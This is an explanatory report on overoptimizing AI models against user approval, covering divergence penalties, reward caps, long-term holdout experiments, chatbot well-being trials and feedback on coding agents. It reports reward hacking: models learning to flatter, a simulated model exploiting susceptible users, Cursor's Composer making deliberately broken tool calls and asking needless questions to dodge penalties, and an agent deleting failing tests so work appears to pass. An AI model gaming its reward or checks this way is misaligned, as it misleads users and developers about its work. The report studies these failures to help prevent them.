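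Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty only improves the result when errors have light tails and are independent of true quality. But Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, which should not happen if both conditions hold. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails. The flattery example fits this, since the reply with the largest error also has the lowest value.

Heavy tails are probably not the main danger with thumbs ratings. If the reward is the predicted probability of a thumbs-up, it can't exceed 1, so it can't have a heavy tail. A developer who uses an unbounded score, such as the log-odds of a thumbs-up, should check its extreme values before relying on the penalty.

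### Other ways to measure distance

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence, the average of π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 over the new model's replies. A reply that becomes 100 times more likely contributes log 100, about 4.6, to the KL average and 99 to the chi-squared average. The chi-squared penalty is therefore much larger for replies that the base almost never gives.

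In the running example, the KL penalty with β = 0.25 gives an average reward of 0.646 and a flattering share of 44.5%. The policy that reaches the same average reward with the smallest chi-squared divergence has 5.4% plain, 62.1% warm and 32.5% flattering replies. It gives more warm replies, which were already fairly common, and its true value is 0.521 instead of 0.401. The example favours chi-squared because warm replies happen to be the best as well as common, and even so, nearly a third of the replies are flattering.

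The main attraction of this penalty is a guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation between measured and true reward across the base model's replies. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (measured gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²))

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence and both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. The correlation in the example is 0.24. At β = 1, the formula guarantees a rise in true value of at least 0.003, and the actual rise is 0.004. At β = 0.25 the guarantee is negative, so it promises nothing, and true value does in fact fall.

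To use the formula, a developer needs to estimate the correlation ρ from trustworthy ratings of a sample of the base model's replies. Experts could provide these ratings for factual questions. The strength of the penalty is then σ√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the measured reward. For example, the strength is 0.97σ when the correlation is 0.24 and 0.44σ when it is 0.9. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same rule.

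The practical benefit for chat is less clear than the theory. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, where a larger reward model again served as the true reward, the base model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94. The KL results had a standard deviation of 0.27 across five runs, so the 0.13 gap between the penalties may be noise. Both did far better than no penalty.

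The second change is to compare a policy with the base policy by its occupancy measure, which covers how often the policy reaches each situation as well as what it does there. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly smaller doses at each step stayed close to the base policy in its choices, but over time the patient's blood sugar moved far outside the healthy range. In this simulation, the usual penalty on choices did not improve on the base policy, while a penalty on the occupancy measure did.

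An ordinary KL penalty and an occupancy penalty are identical for a single reply, but they differ over ten sessions about a quarrel between brothers. Each reply can be almost as likely as it was under the base model, yet the user can end up convinced that his family envies him, which would seldom have happened with the base model. An occupancy penalty could count that outcome as a departure, but only if the developer's record of the situation includes what the user believes. The developer also has to estimate the divergence by training another model to distinguish the trained model's conversations from the base model's, which is harder than computing an ordinary KL penalty.

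### Stopping early, capping rewards and setting minimum standards

Instead of using a penalty, a developer can stop training early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the two methods gave the same quality because the true score depended only on how far the model had moved. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Early stopping is simpler, but it requires regular checks against a trusted measure and doesn't change the direction in which training moves the model. Lowering the weight on user approval is a similar approach, which Han and colleagues used to arrive at the moderate candidate.

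A cap on the reward does change the direction in which training moves the model. If the developer counts any approval score above 0.5 as 0.5, a warm reply and a flattering reply that both score above 0.5 earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the flattering one. The fixed boost in Meta's survey-based video ranker was a cap of this kind.

As a next step, Han and colleagues suggest a minimum standard under which the heart score would count only for replies that are helpful enough, so "bye" would remain acceptable only at the end of a conversation. The weakness of such a rule is that it can miss replies it should catch. The last row of the table assumes that the developer's check catches 90% of the flattering replies and that the model can learn which kinds get through.

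| | Flattering share at β = 1 | Flattering share at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty only | 9.7% | 96.3% |
| KL penalty, reward capped at 0.5 | 6.1% | 14.9% |
| KL penalty, check that catches 90% of flattery | 1.1% | 72.3% |

The check works very well when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is strong, but under a weak penalty the 10% of bad replies that the check misses become the model's usual replies, much as Williams and colleagues' booking assistant learned to get around its judge. A developer who adds a minimum standard therefore still needs to limit optimization.

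The cap holds up better under heavy optimization, but only because 0.5 happened to be the right level. A cap of 0.9 would hardly help. A cap also discards information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program, where capping the rewards removes the incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses. For an assistant, a capped approval score would be the same for a pleasant reply and one that solved a problem the user had struggled with for weeks. The developer also has to cap the score of each reply, since Kwa and colleagues show that capping the average reward leaves the problem of extreme scores in place.

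### If the starting model already flatters

All penalties of this kind rely on the base policy being safe, but the base may itself be sycophantic. When OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update, it went back to a version that its chief executive considered too sycophantic. Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee has the same limit, because it ensures only that the new model will be no worse than the base.

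The objection is right. A strong penalty limits the damage a bad reward can do, but it also makes it harder for a good reward to correct a flawed base model. Suppose the base model flatters in 30% of its replies and the developer wants 5%. With β = 1, the reward for flattering replies would have to be about 2.1 points below the reward for the others, but rewards in the running example span only 0.8 points. With β = 0.25, a gap of about 0.5 would be enough.

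The developer therefore has to check the base model for flattery before choosing β. One option is to use a model from before any training on user feedback, though it may flatter too, since expert annotators and its training text can also favour agreement. Another is to reduce flattery first, using an expert-checked reward and a weak penalty, and then use the repaired model as the anchor for later training on user ratings.

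The developer also needs a standard that doesn't depend on any model. It could keep a fixed set of prompts, such as weak business plans and one-sided accounts of family quarrels, and have experts count how many replies flatter the user. If the target is 5% and the base model flatters the user in 30% of its replies, a small KL divergence from the base model is a sign that the developer hasn't fixed the problem.

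## Measuring delayed effects with long-term holdout groups

Counting a model's flattering replies to a fixed set of prompts measures its behavior, but not how using it for a year affects people. Platforms use long-term holdout groups to look for slow effects, and some of the effects they found changed direction over time.

### Results that changed direction

Facebook once gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality terms, the parts of the score that push down poor material. The biggest difference was that the ranking no longer demoted clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertising. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users, though Cunningham and colleagues don't say by how much.

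YouTube tried the opposite change and began to demote videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a holdout group.

A launch test of one or two weeks would probably have favoured the wrong version both times, perhaps because people need many disappointments before they change a habit. Someone who clicks on a misleading headline adds to that day's click count, but starts opening the app less often only much later.

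An effect can also change in size over time without changing direction. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, cite an experiment at the music service Pandora that varied the number of audio ads for 21 months. Listeners were three times as sensitive to the ads as a one-month test would have suggested. Nobody knows how typical these cases are, since companies publish few holdout results and a reversal is more interesting to report than an effect that stays the same.

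### How Google separated learning from immediate effects

If a search page shows more ads, clicks on ads rise at once because there is more to click on. If the extra ads are poor, people gradually learn to ignore them. A three-month A/B test measures both effects together, and the learned effect is usually so small that a holiday season or an unrelated change to the page can obscure it.

*Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured the learned part separately. The figures below are invented and show ad clicks per 1,000 searches.

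| | Ordinary page today | Extra ads today |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary page for the past three months | 100 | 110 |
| Extra ads for the past three months | 94 | 103 |

The A/B test compares 103 with 100, a gain of 3. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain two further comparisons. The first uses a post-period, in which both groups get the ordinary page again. The groups differ only in what they saw before, so the gap between 94 and 100 must come from learning.

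A post-period gives no results until the treatment has ended. Google therefore also picks a fresh random set of users each day, shows them the extra ads for that day only, and compares them with people who have had the extra ads throughout. Here that means 110 against 103, and engineers can watch the gap grow. (It needn't equal the gap in the post-period, because people who ignore ads lose more clicks when there are more ads to ignore.)

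Across ten changes to the ads system, the learned effect approached its final level roughly exponentially. If the final level in the example is −9 clicks and the time constant is 60 days, the learned effect after t days is −9 × (1 − e^(−t/60)). That gives −1.9 clicks after two weeks and −7 after three months. A two-week test would therefore show a gain of about 8 clicks, although the lasting gain is 1.

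Google found that people learned to ignore ads or to notice them depending on the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked. It then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business, but they don't publish the size of either benefit.

The team also built a model that forecasts long-term effects from short-term measurements. Each data point was a study of about three months, so the model had very few, and it did not handle changes to the page's design well. To build such a model, an assistant's developer would first need a similar collection of finished studies. Simulated users would not replace those studies, according to *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), because the developer must assume both that the simulation matches people's short-term behaviour and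 that short-term behaviour predicts long-term effects.

The post-period is the part most worth borrowing, because it can detect preference shaping directly. A developer could give one group the current assistant for three months and another group a version trained without user ratings. Both groups would then rate the same set of candid replies. If people who had the current assistant rate those replies lower, the assistant has probably changed their standard. The developer should use replies written in advance, because an assistant with memory would keep adapting to what each user told it during the three months.

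### Groups that platforms have kept for years

Since 2013, Facebook has kept a random group of users almost free of ads. The group made up 0.5% of all users when Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied it in 2022. Facebook assigns people to the group when they open an account, so they have never had the usual ads. The researchers, most of them Meta employees at the time, surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries. They offered each person a random sum, between $5 and $100 in the United States, to give up Facebook for a month, and honoured some of the choices to give people a reason to answer truthfully.

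The median user wanted $31.95 to give up Facebook without ads and $31.04 to give it up with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The survey was large enough to reliably detect a gap of $3.18. Yet people who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. Judged by time spent, the ads made the product worse, but the valuations suggest that users hardly minded them. Both figures leave out anyone who quit Facebook because of the ads, since the survey went only to people active in the past month.

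Whether Twitter's chronological group saw more abuse than users with the normal ranking depends on the unit of measurement. The share of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8% higher in the chronological feeds. But users in this group saw 38% fewer posts a day, so each of them saw about a third fewer such posts in total (0.62 × 1.08 = 0.67). A developer comparing assistants similarly has to choose between measuring harm per reply and harm per person.

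In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare those who had its new ranking, which favoured "meaningful social interaction", with a group held out from it for six months, and found no difference in general well-being. Cunningham and colleagues warn that such results don't prove platforms have no effect. For example, publishers change what they write to suit a new ranking, and people in the holdout read the same publishers. Similarly, people held out from an AI assistant still get emails that colleagues wrote with one, so comparing the two groups would miss any effect that reaches both.

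### How many people a holdout needs

Even for direct effects, a null result is only as reassuring as the smallest effect the survey could have revealed. Take two groups of n people each and an outcome measured in standard deviations. The standard error of the difference between their averages is √(2/n). For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true effect δ has to be 2.8 standard errors, of which 1.96 gets the average result to the threshold and 0.84 lifts 80% of results over it. Solving δ = 2.8 × √(2/n) for n gives

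n = 2 × 2.8²/δ² = 15.7/δ²

| True average effect (standard deviations) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 393 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 |

If Facebook's 100,000 people were split evenly, the survey could reliably detect an effect of about 0.018 standard deviations. That rules out a large average change in well-being, but not a large change for a few people. If an assistant lowered well-being by 0.5 standard deviations for 2% of its users and did not affect the rest, the average effect would be 0.01 standard deviations. The developer would need 157,000 people per group to detect it reliably.

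If the developer can identify the susceptible 2% beforehand, it needs only 63 of them per group, because 15.7/0.5² is 62.8. Finding 63 means screening about 3,150 users per group, a fiftieth of the original number. But if only half of the people flagged by the screening are susceptible, the average effect among them falls to 0.25 and the number needed per group rises to 251.

The real group may be even smaller. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment. An effect of 0.5 confined to these users would average 0.00075 across all users, so a developer would need 28 million people in each group to detect it. Screening would reduce that to 42,000.

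The developer must use information from before the experiment to flag susceptible users. If it instead compares users who became attached during the year, the comparison is no longer random, because different kinds of people may have become attached to each version. The developer should also keep the flag away from the assistant and its training data, because a model in Williams and colleagues' simulation learned to exploit susceptible users when it could recognize them.

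The holdout needs only half as many people, about 78,500 for an effect of 0.01, if everyone outside it serves as the comparison group. If the developer also asks the same question before the experiment and the two answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first answer roughly halves that number again (1 − 0.7² = 0.51).

### What to withhold

With a feed, the usual choice is to withhold new features. An assistant's developer has several options, and each answers a different question.

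| Withheld from the holdout | What the comparison measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| New model versions | The combined effect of all updates | Old models fall behind |
| One reward signal, such as thumbs ratings | The effect of training on that signal | Each release needs a second version |
| Memory | The effect of an assistant that knows the user | Users notice the gap and may go elsewhere |
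| The assistant itself | The effect of using it at all | Few people agree to stop |

Long-term holdouts are hard to run with a frozen model, which seems the natural equivalent of a feed holdout. After a year, the frozen assistant lacks skills that people expect, and the company has to keep running an old system for a few users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that developers lost access to GPT-4o in February 2026, the same month OpenAI permanently removed it from ChatGPT.

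Improved skill can also hide worse behaviour. Suppose a year of updates raises users' life satisfaction by 0.06 standard deviations because the assistant is better at practical work, but lowers it by 0.04 because the assistant flatters them more. Comparing these users with a holdout group kept on last year's model would show only the net gain of 0.02, and the company would have no reason to look further.

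The comparison can also make a better model look worse. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which two models each write a usable reply to 90% of routine requests, but the new model's replies are more often excellent. Users who get an excellent reply come back with something difficult, such as an email about a conflict at work. The new model writes a usable reply to 70% of difficult requests, compared with 30% for the old model. But it gets so many more of them that its overall success rate is about 81%, compared with 87% for the old model. A developer can avoid this mistake by comparing success separately for each type of task, or by giving both models the same stored requests.

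Developers can avoid most of these problems by withholding one reward signal. For every release, the developer trains a second version from the same starting model with the same data, minus the thumbs ratings and any reward model built on them. The holdout group always gets the latest second version, so its users have a model with up-to-date skills, and a difference that appears after a year comes from the approval signal. Han and colleagues at Meta have already built versions of this kind by varying only the weight on predicted hearts, but they did not follow users for months.

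The twin requires an extra run of the last training stage and a second round of safety checks. It also can't reveal flattery that both versions share, such as a habit learned from expert annotators. Running a small frozen group alongside the twin would help detect shared flattery. The developer could start a new frozen group every six months and close each after a year, so that no model gets very old.

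Memory is easier to withhold because it is a separate feature, and it is worth testing separately because stored profiles made models more agreeable in the study by Jain and colleagues. A developer would have to pay volunteers to go without the assistant altogether. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid ChatGPT users $80 to stop using AI assistants for two weeks, plus $22.25 for completing surveys. At those rates, and with the smaller payments they made to their control group, a trial with 1,570 people in each group would cost about $200,000 before allowing for dropouts.

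### How long, which outcomes, and who decides

The feed results suggest running a holdout for at least three months, since the YouTube change that eventually produced a gain still showed a loss at three weeks. A year is better for an assistant, because people may consult it about a divorce or a new job only once or twice in that time, and the consequences take months to appear.

Users also need time to discover what a new model can do. Li points out that people who have learned not to ask the old model for something will not ask the new one either, so an experiment can miss a real improvement at first. Early habits may also last, since *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) found in chat logs that people whose first requests were more varied kept using the assistant for longer. Curious people may simply be more likely to stay, but the finding is still a reason to follow new and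 existing users separately.

The company's logs already record return visits, usage and complaints. To measure the outcomes that matter most, the developer has to ask users about facts outside the product, such as whether the code the assistant wrote still runs or how many evenings they spent with friends. The developer should ask everyone before the experiment starts and again at fixed intervals. Questions about a problem should cover how bad it was as well as whether it occurred. In 2020, Instagram compared users with a holdout group and found that recent changes had made bullying less severe but not less common.

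Users who leave are the hardest part of measuring delayed effects. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, for about a year, and only 439 of the original 1,182 answered the second survey. At that response rate, a developer would have to start with 17,000 people per group to end with 6,280. Larger groups don't help if the two versions drive away different people. Suppose the new model makes 200 of 1,000 users unhappy, the old one makes 100 unhappy, and all of them quit. A survey of the remaining users would find everyone content in both groups. The developer therefore has to contact people outside the product, for example by email, and count departures as an outcome.

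A user who disappears may also come back. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic on OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, describes "resurrection jumps" in the number of active users. Many will have used a rival's assistant in the meantime. If 30% of a holdout gets the withheld feature elsewhere, the measured effect shrinks to 70% of its true size and the developer needs about twice as many people to detect it (1/0.7² = 2.04). The developer should ask about other assistants in every survey. It should also analyse people in their assigned groups, because those who switch differ from those who don't.

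The team that launches new models shouldn't decide when the experiment ends, since it has the most to lose from a bad result. Someone else in the company, with the power to delay a launch, should write down the outcomes and the stopping rule before the experiment starts. Without a rule, chance will often produce a result that seems to justify stopping. If the team checks one outcome every month for a year and stops at the first result significant at the 5% level, it has about a one in five chance of finding an effect when there is none. Requiring significance at the 0.4% level for each check (0.05/12) keeps that chance below 5%.

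The standard of evidence can be lower for harm than for benefit. If users on one version report self-harm more often, waiting for the usual level of certainty would be wrong. Safety fixes should also go to everyone at once, including the holdout group, even though each shared fix removes a difference between the groups being compared.

### Trials of chatbot use

No developer appears to have published results from a long-term holdout for a general assistant. Some may have one, just as Facebook had a no-ads group for eleven years before the study of its users' valuations came out. Public evidence comes from randomized trials that last a few weeks.

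OpenAI and MIT ran one of the first large trials of how chatbot use affects well-being, with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages over four weeks. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports the trial alongside an analysis of real ChatGPT use. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to different kinds of conversation. Neither assignment had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four, but loneliness may have led them to use it more. Text and the two voices had about 327 people each, so a simple comparison could reliably detect only effects above 0.22 standard deviations. The trial therefore can't rule out effects of the size common in feeds.

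In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activations to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. A developer who collected ratings only on the first day would have overestimated the lasting difference in engagement almost threefold.

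Meanwhile, people became more attached to all versions, feeling sadder each week when conversations ended. This sadness rose faster with the relationship-seeking versions, which had no detectable effect on emotional or social health after a month. People assigned to discuss personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

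*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans, who either discussed personal questions every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used none. Afterward, people who had used the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real social lives than those who had used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with others as before. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. An A/B test that measured choice would have selected the version that later left people less satisfied with their social lives.

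The trial by Zhao and colleagues is closer to a true holdout because it withheld the assistant from people who already used it. They assigned 625 ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked 36 websites in the participants' browsers. Although most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical work, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, who also met others in person more often. Some asked a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Two weeks after the trial, loneliness was still 0.16 standard deviations lower.

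This result is the most surprising and needs some caution. The researchers had planned for effects of at least 0.3. When a trial is too small for the effect it studies, its significant results tend to overstate that effect, although repeated surveys made this trial more precise than its size suggests. About 86% of the two-week group finished, compared with 74% of the one-day group, perhaps because of the $80. Participants also knew what they were giving up and may have made an effort to see friends.

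*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) found the opposite result for Flourish, a chatbot app built for well-being. In a six-week randomized trial, Flourish users had more positive feelings than a control group, by 0.33 standard deviations, and their loneliness fell faster. Both findings can be true, because Flourish is designed to improve people's social lives, whereas ChatGPT may replace social contact such as phone calls.

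In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin argues that the answer depends on what people would otherwise have done. He cites an experiment in which fifteen minutes with GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger online, while watching YouTube did not reduce it. The chatbot would therefore look helpful compared with YouTube but not compared with talking to a stranger. Some researchers now include a group that uses no AI, as in the three-week trial of the companion app Replika reported in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). A developer who withholds an assistant from some users should ask them what they did instead.

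Year-long follow-ups exist, but they don't compare randomly assigned groups over that time. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) returned to people from an earlier experiment, 89 of whom had used a chatbot for five weeks on the researchers' instructions, and examined which of their characteristics predicted problematic use. After the experiment, they had used AI as they liked. Longer controlled trials are hard to run. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), an overview of methods, warns that a long schedule of sessions makes people drop out and that participants may behave differently when observed. A developer with a holdout group would avoid both problems, at least for outcomes in its logs, because users would just keep using the product.

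### When people lose a model they rely on

The protests over GPT-4o in August 2025 show how people can react when a company takes away something that has become part of their lives. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from the first nine days. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model, and about 13% described depending on it for work. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Lai concludes that the loss of choice turned private grief into a collective protest. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of how common such feelings were among ChatGPT's users.

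A holdout can cause the same harm when it starts or when it ends. At the start, people may lose a feature they had. Facebook avoids this by assigning people to its no-ads group when they sign up. A developer could do the same with memory, since people don't miss a feature they have never used. With this approach, the results apply only to new users.

Ending a holdout is harder on its members if they have been kept on an old model. They will have spent a year with an assistant that everyone else has lost, and some will have grown fond of it by the time it is withdrawn. This is another reason to give the holdout a current twin, which changes with every release anyway. A developer that does freeze a model should give members notice, offer both versions side by side for some weeks, and keep following members after the switch.

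Companies should ask permission before running a year-long experiment on people who use the product for emotional support, even though they rarely do so for a two-week test of a new model. A developer could invite users to join a research group, explain that some of them will get a different version, randomize only those who agree, and let them leave at any time. Volunteers will differ from other users, but the comparison among them remains fair.

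Volunteers would probably not include the people withdrawal would hurt most. Everyone in the trial by Zhao and colleagues was willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and someone who regards an assistant as their closest friend would probably have refused. Their result suggests that a break does not harm the average willing user. It does not justify cutting off someone who relies on an assistant in a crisis, and developers should exclude such people from any experiment that withholds the assistant.

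### If users return because they have become dependent

If a year-long holdout shows that people with the current model return on more days than people with the twin, the model may be more valuable to them, or it may have made them dependent on it. The company will probably treat the result as proof of value. Running the experiment for longer doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because dependence takes time to develop.

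Retention can't reveal a problem if people keep using something they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues looked for this pattern in individual participants and found that 23% grew sadder about conversations ending even as they liked the chatbot less.

Most of that 23% can't be due to the warmer versions. The researchers estimate one extra case for every 23 people who talked to a warmer, relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one. Together with their odds ratio of 1.28, this implies rates of about 25% with the warmer versions and 21% with the colder ones. Some of the 21% may reflect noise in people's weekly answers, or the effect of ending any daily routine. For people who discussed personal matters with a warmer version, the estimate was one extra case in 11, compared with people who discussed politics with a colder one.

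Distress at losing an assistant doesn't prove harmful dependence either. A programmer who loses useful tools will be upset for good reason, as were the people in Lai's sample who had built their work around GPT-4o. Paying users to stop, the method used in the Facebook study, has the same weakness, since harmfully dependent users and users who benefit from the assistant would both ask for a lot of money.

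A better test is to see how people do during a break. Within each half of the holdout experiment, the developer could pay a random set of volunteers to stop using assistants for two weeks. If people on the current model do better without it, while people on the twin do worse without theirs, then the extra visits to the current model probably weren't helping them. This test needs more people because it compares two differences. Each of the four groups needs 31.4/δ² people, or 3,140 for an effect of 0.1.

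Zhao and colleagues' results show how hard it can be to interpret a break from AI. Two weeks after the break ended, people in the longer-break group reported using AI less than the others, but the difference was not significant among those who shared their ChatGPT records. The longer-break group also felt more competent and independent. Their working hours had not changed during the break, but the researchers did not measure how much work they got done, which is the main thing a practical assistant is supposed to improve.

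Retention can also fall because a better assistant solves in one visit what used to take three. A developer should therefore count a rise in return visits as a success only when outcomes outside the product, such as finished work or users' relationships, also improve. If visits rise and those outcomes stay flat, the developer should delay the release until it has tested for dependence.

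## Feedback on agents that carry out tasks

An agent is an assistant that carries out multi-step tasks using tools, for example to edit code or send messages. Someone who asks an agent to repair a website's login page gets back the changed website, perhaps an hour later, and a short summary of the work. Few people rate that work with a thumbs button, but they do keep or undo the changes, and the agent's developer can learn from that choice.

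Most of the evidence comes from programming, where software records every change. Programmers usually submit work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared code.

| Signal | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The user accepts an edit | The edit looked right | The user may not have read it |
| The edit is still there weeks later | Nobody needed to replace it | Nobody may have used that part of the program |
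| A colleague merges the pull request | The work passed review | The review may have been a single click |
| The user undoes the work | The user saw a fault | The user may have had a change of plan |
| The user complains or asks again | The first attempt failed | Users complain only about faults they notice |

Users have more reason to be careful with these signals than with a thumbs-up, because keeping bad code causes them problems later. But people delegate work to save time, and checking 2,000 lines of code properly could take most of a day. A user in a hurry will read the agent's summary instead, so their feedback will depend on what the agent included in it.

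Faults can also take a long time to appear. A date calculation that fails on 29 February may sit in merged code for years after the developer has rewarded the model for it.

Some of the burden agents create falls on people who give no feedback. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to chase a late delivery, and it sends the supplier eleven messages in a day. The owner is delighted when the parcel arrives, but the supplier has lost an afternoon and has no way to give feedback on the agent.

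### Cursor's training on live responses

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent that can run on the company's own model, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company trains Composer on real users' responses. Coding models normally train in simulated environments. Jackson and colleagues argue that the computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person giving the instructions is much harder.

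Each cycle starts with a version of the model that is already serving users. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from the model's interactions with them, turns users' responses into rewards, and adjusts the model. It then runs the new version through a set of tests and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so the training data stays close to what the current model would produce. Older data would make training harder and overoptimization more likely.

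In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give margins of error or say how long an edit had to stay in the code to count.

They are more forthcoming about reward hacking. Cursor originally discarded any example in which its model, Composer, called a tool incorrectly, for instance with a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Training made failed attempts less likely but did not discourage broken calls, so broken calls became relatively more common. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

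In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits the model made. Composer learned to avoid penalties for risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions instead. Some of these questions are useful, but the reward included no incentive to stop asking and start editing. The share of replies with edits would have collapsed if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes hacking riskier but also harder to get away with, because users with deadlines will complain, unlike a simulation. Their argument holds only for hacks that users or the company can see. If an agent deletes a failing test, the program appears to work, so the user doesn't complain and keeps the edit. Both of Cursor's published quality measures would then improve.

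Small losses between releases can add up here too, as in the earlier example of repeated updates. With a release every five hours, a loss of 0.1% per release would compound to 13% in a month.

Cursor had previously used live training for Tab, its model that suggests code as the programmer types. Cursor reported that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The improvement came almost entirely from withholding suggestions that users would probably have rejected. Programmers may well prefer that, but someone who saw only the acceptance rate would think the model had become much more capable.

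### Feeling faster and being faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can judge if AI tools save them time. In early 2025, researchers at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had sixteen programmers list 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, then randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task.

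Using AI increased the programmers' time by 19%, but afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, and the programmers thought it had taken 48. They had also expected AI to save time before they started, and doing the work did little to correct that belief.

The slowdown result is now out of date because the tools have changed a great deal. In a February update, METR (2026) reported on a second trial with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, and 4% less for new recruits, but both margins of error included zero. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to risk doing without AI, and other programmers refused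 to take part. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse.

The gap between how much people feel AI speeds them up and how much it measurably does may have persisted after the slowdown ended. In a separate survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of that work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Both answers can be honest, since a researcher may use an agent to build a data dashboard in an afternoon that would once have taken a week, even though the project hardly needed one.

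Even the lower figures may be too high. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. A developer who rewarded an agent for how productive its users felt would therefore train on a poor measure, even if those users were honest experts.

### More code and more work for colleagues

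Counting output avoids self-deception, but the result depends on what the developer counts. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active people a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by 180%, the number of projects people worked on by 50%, and the number of software releases by only 30%.

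The researchers attribute the difference to stages that still need people, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which means that more code is a poor replacement for more reviewing. With invented equal weights on the two inputs, their kind of model gives

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

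If both inputs start at 1 and code doubles, output rises by 21%. If the supply of code becomes unlimited, output still rises by only 26%.

Releases may also overstate the benefit. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no rise in total use during the apps' first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data are consistent with both. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits could be larger.

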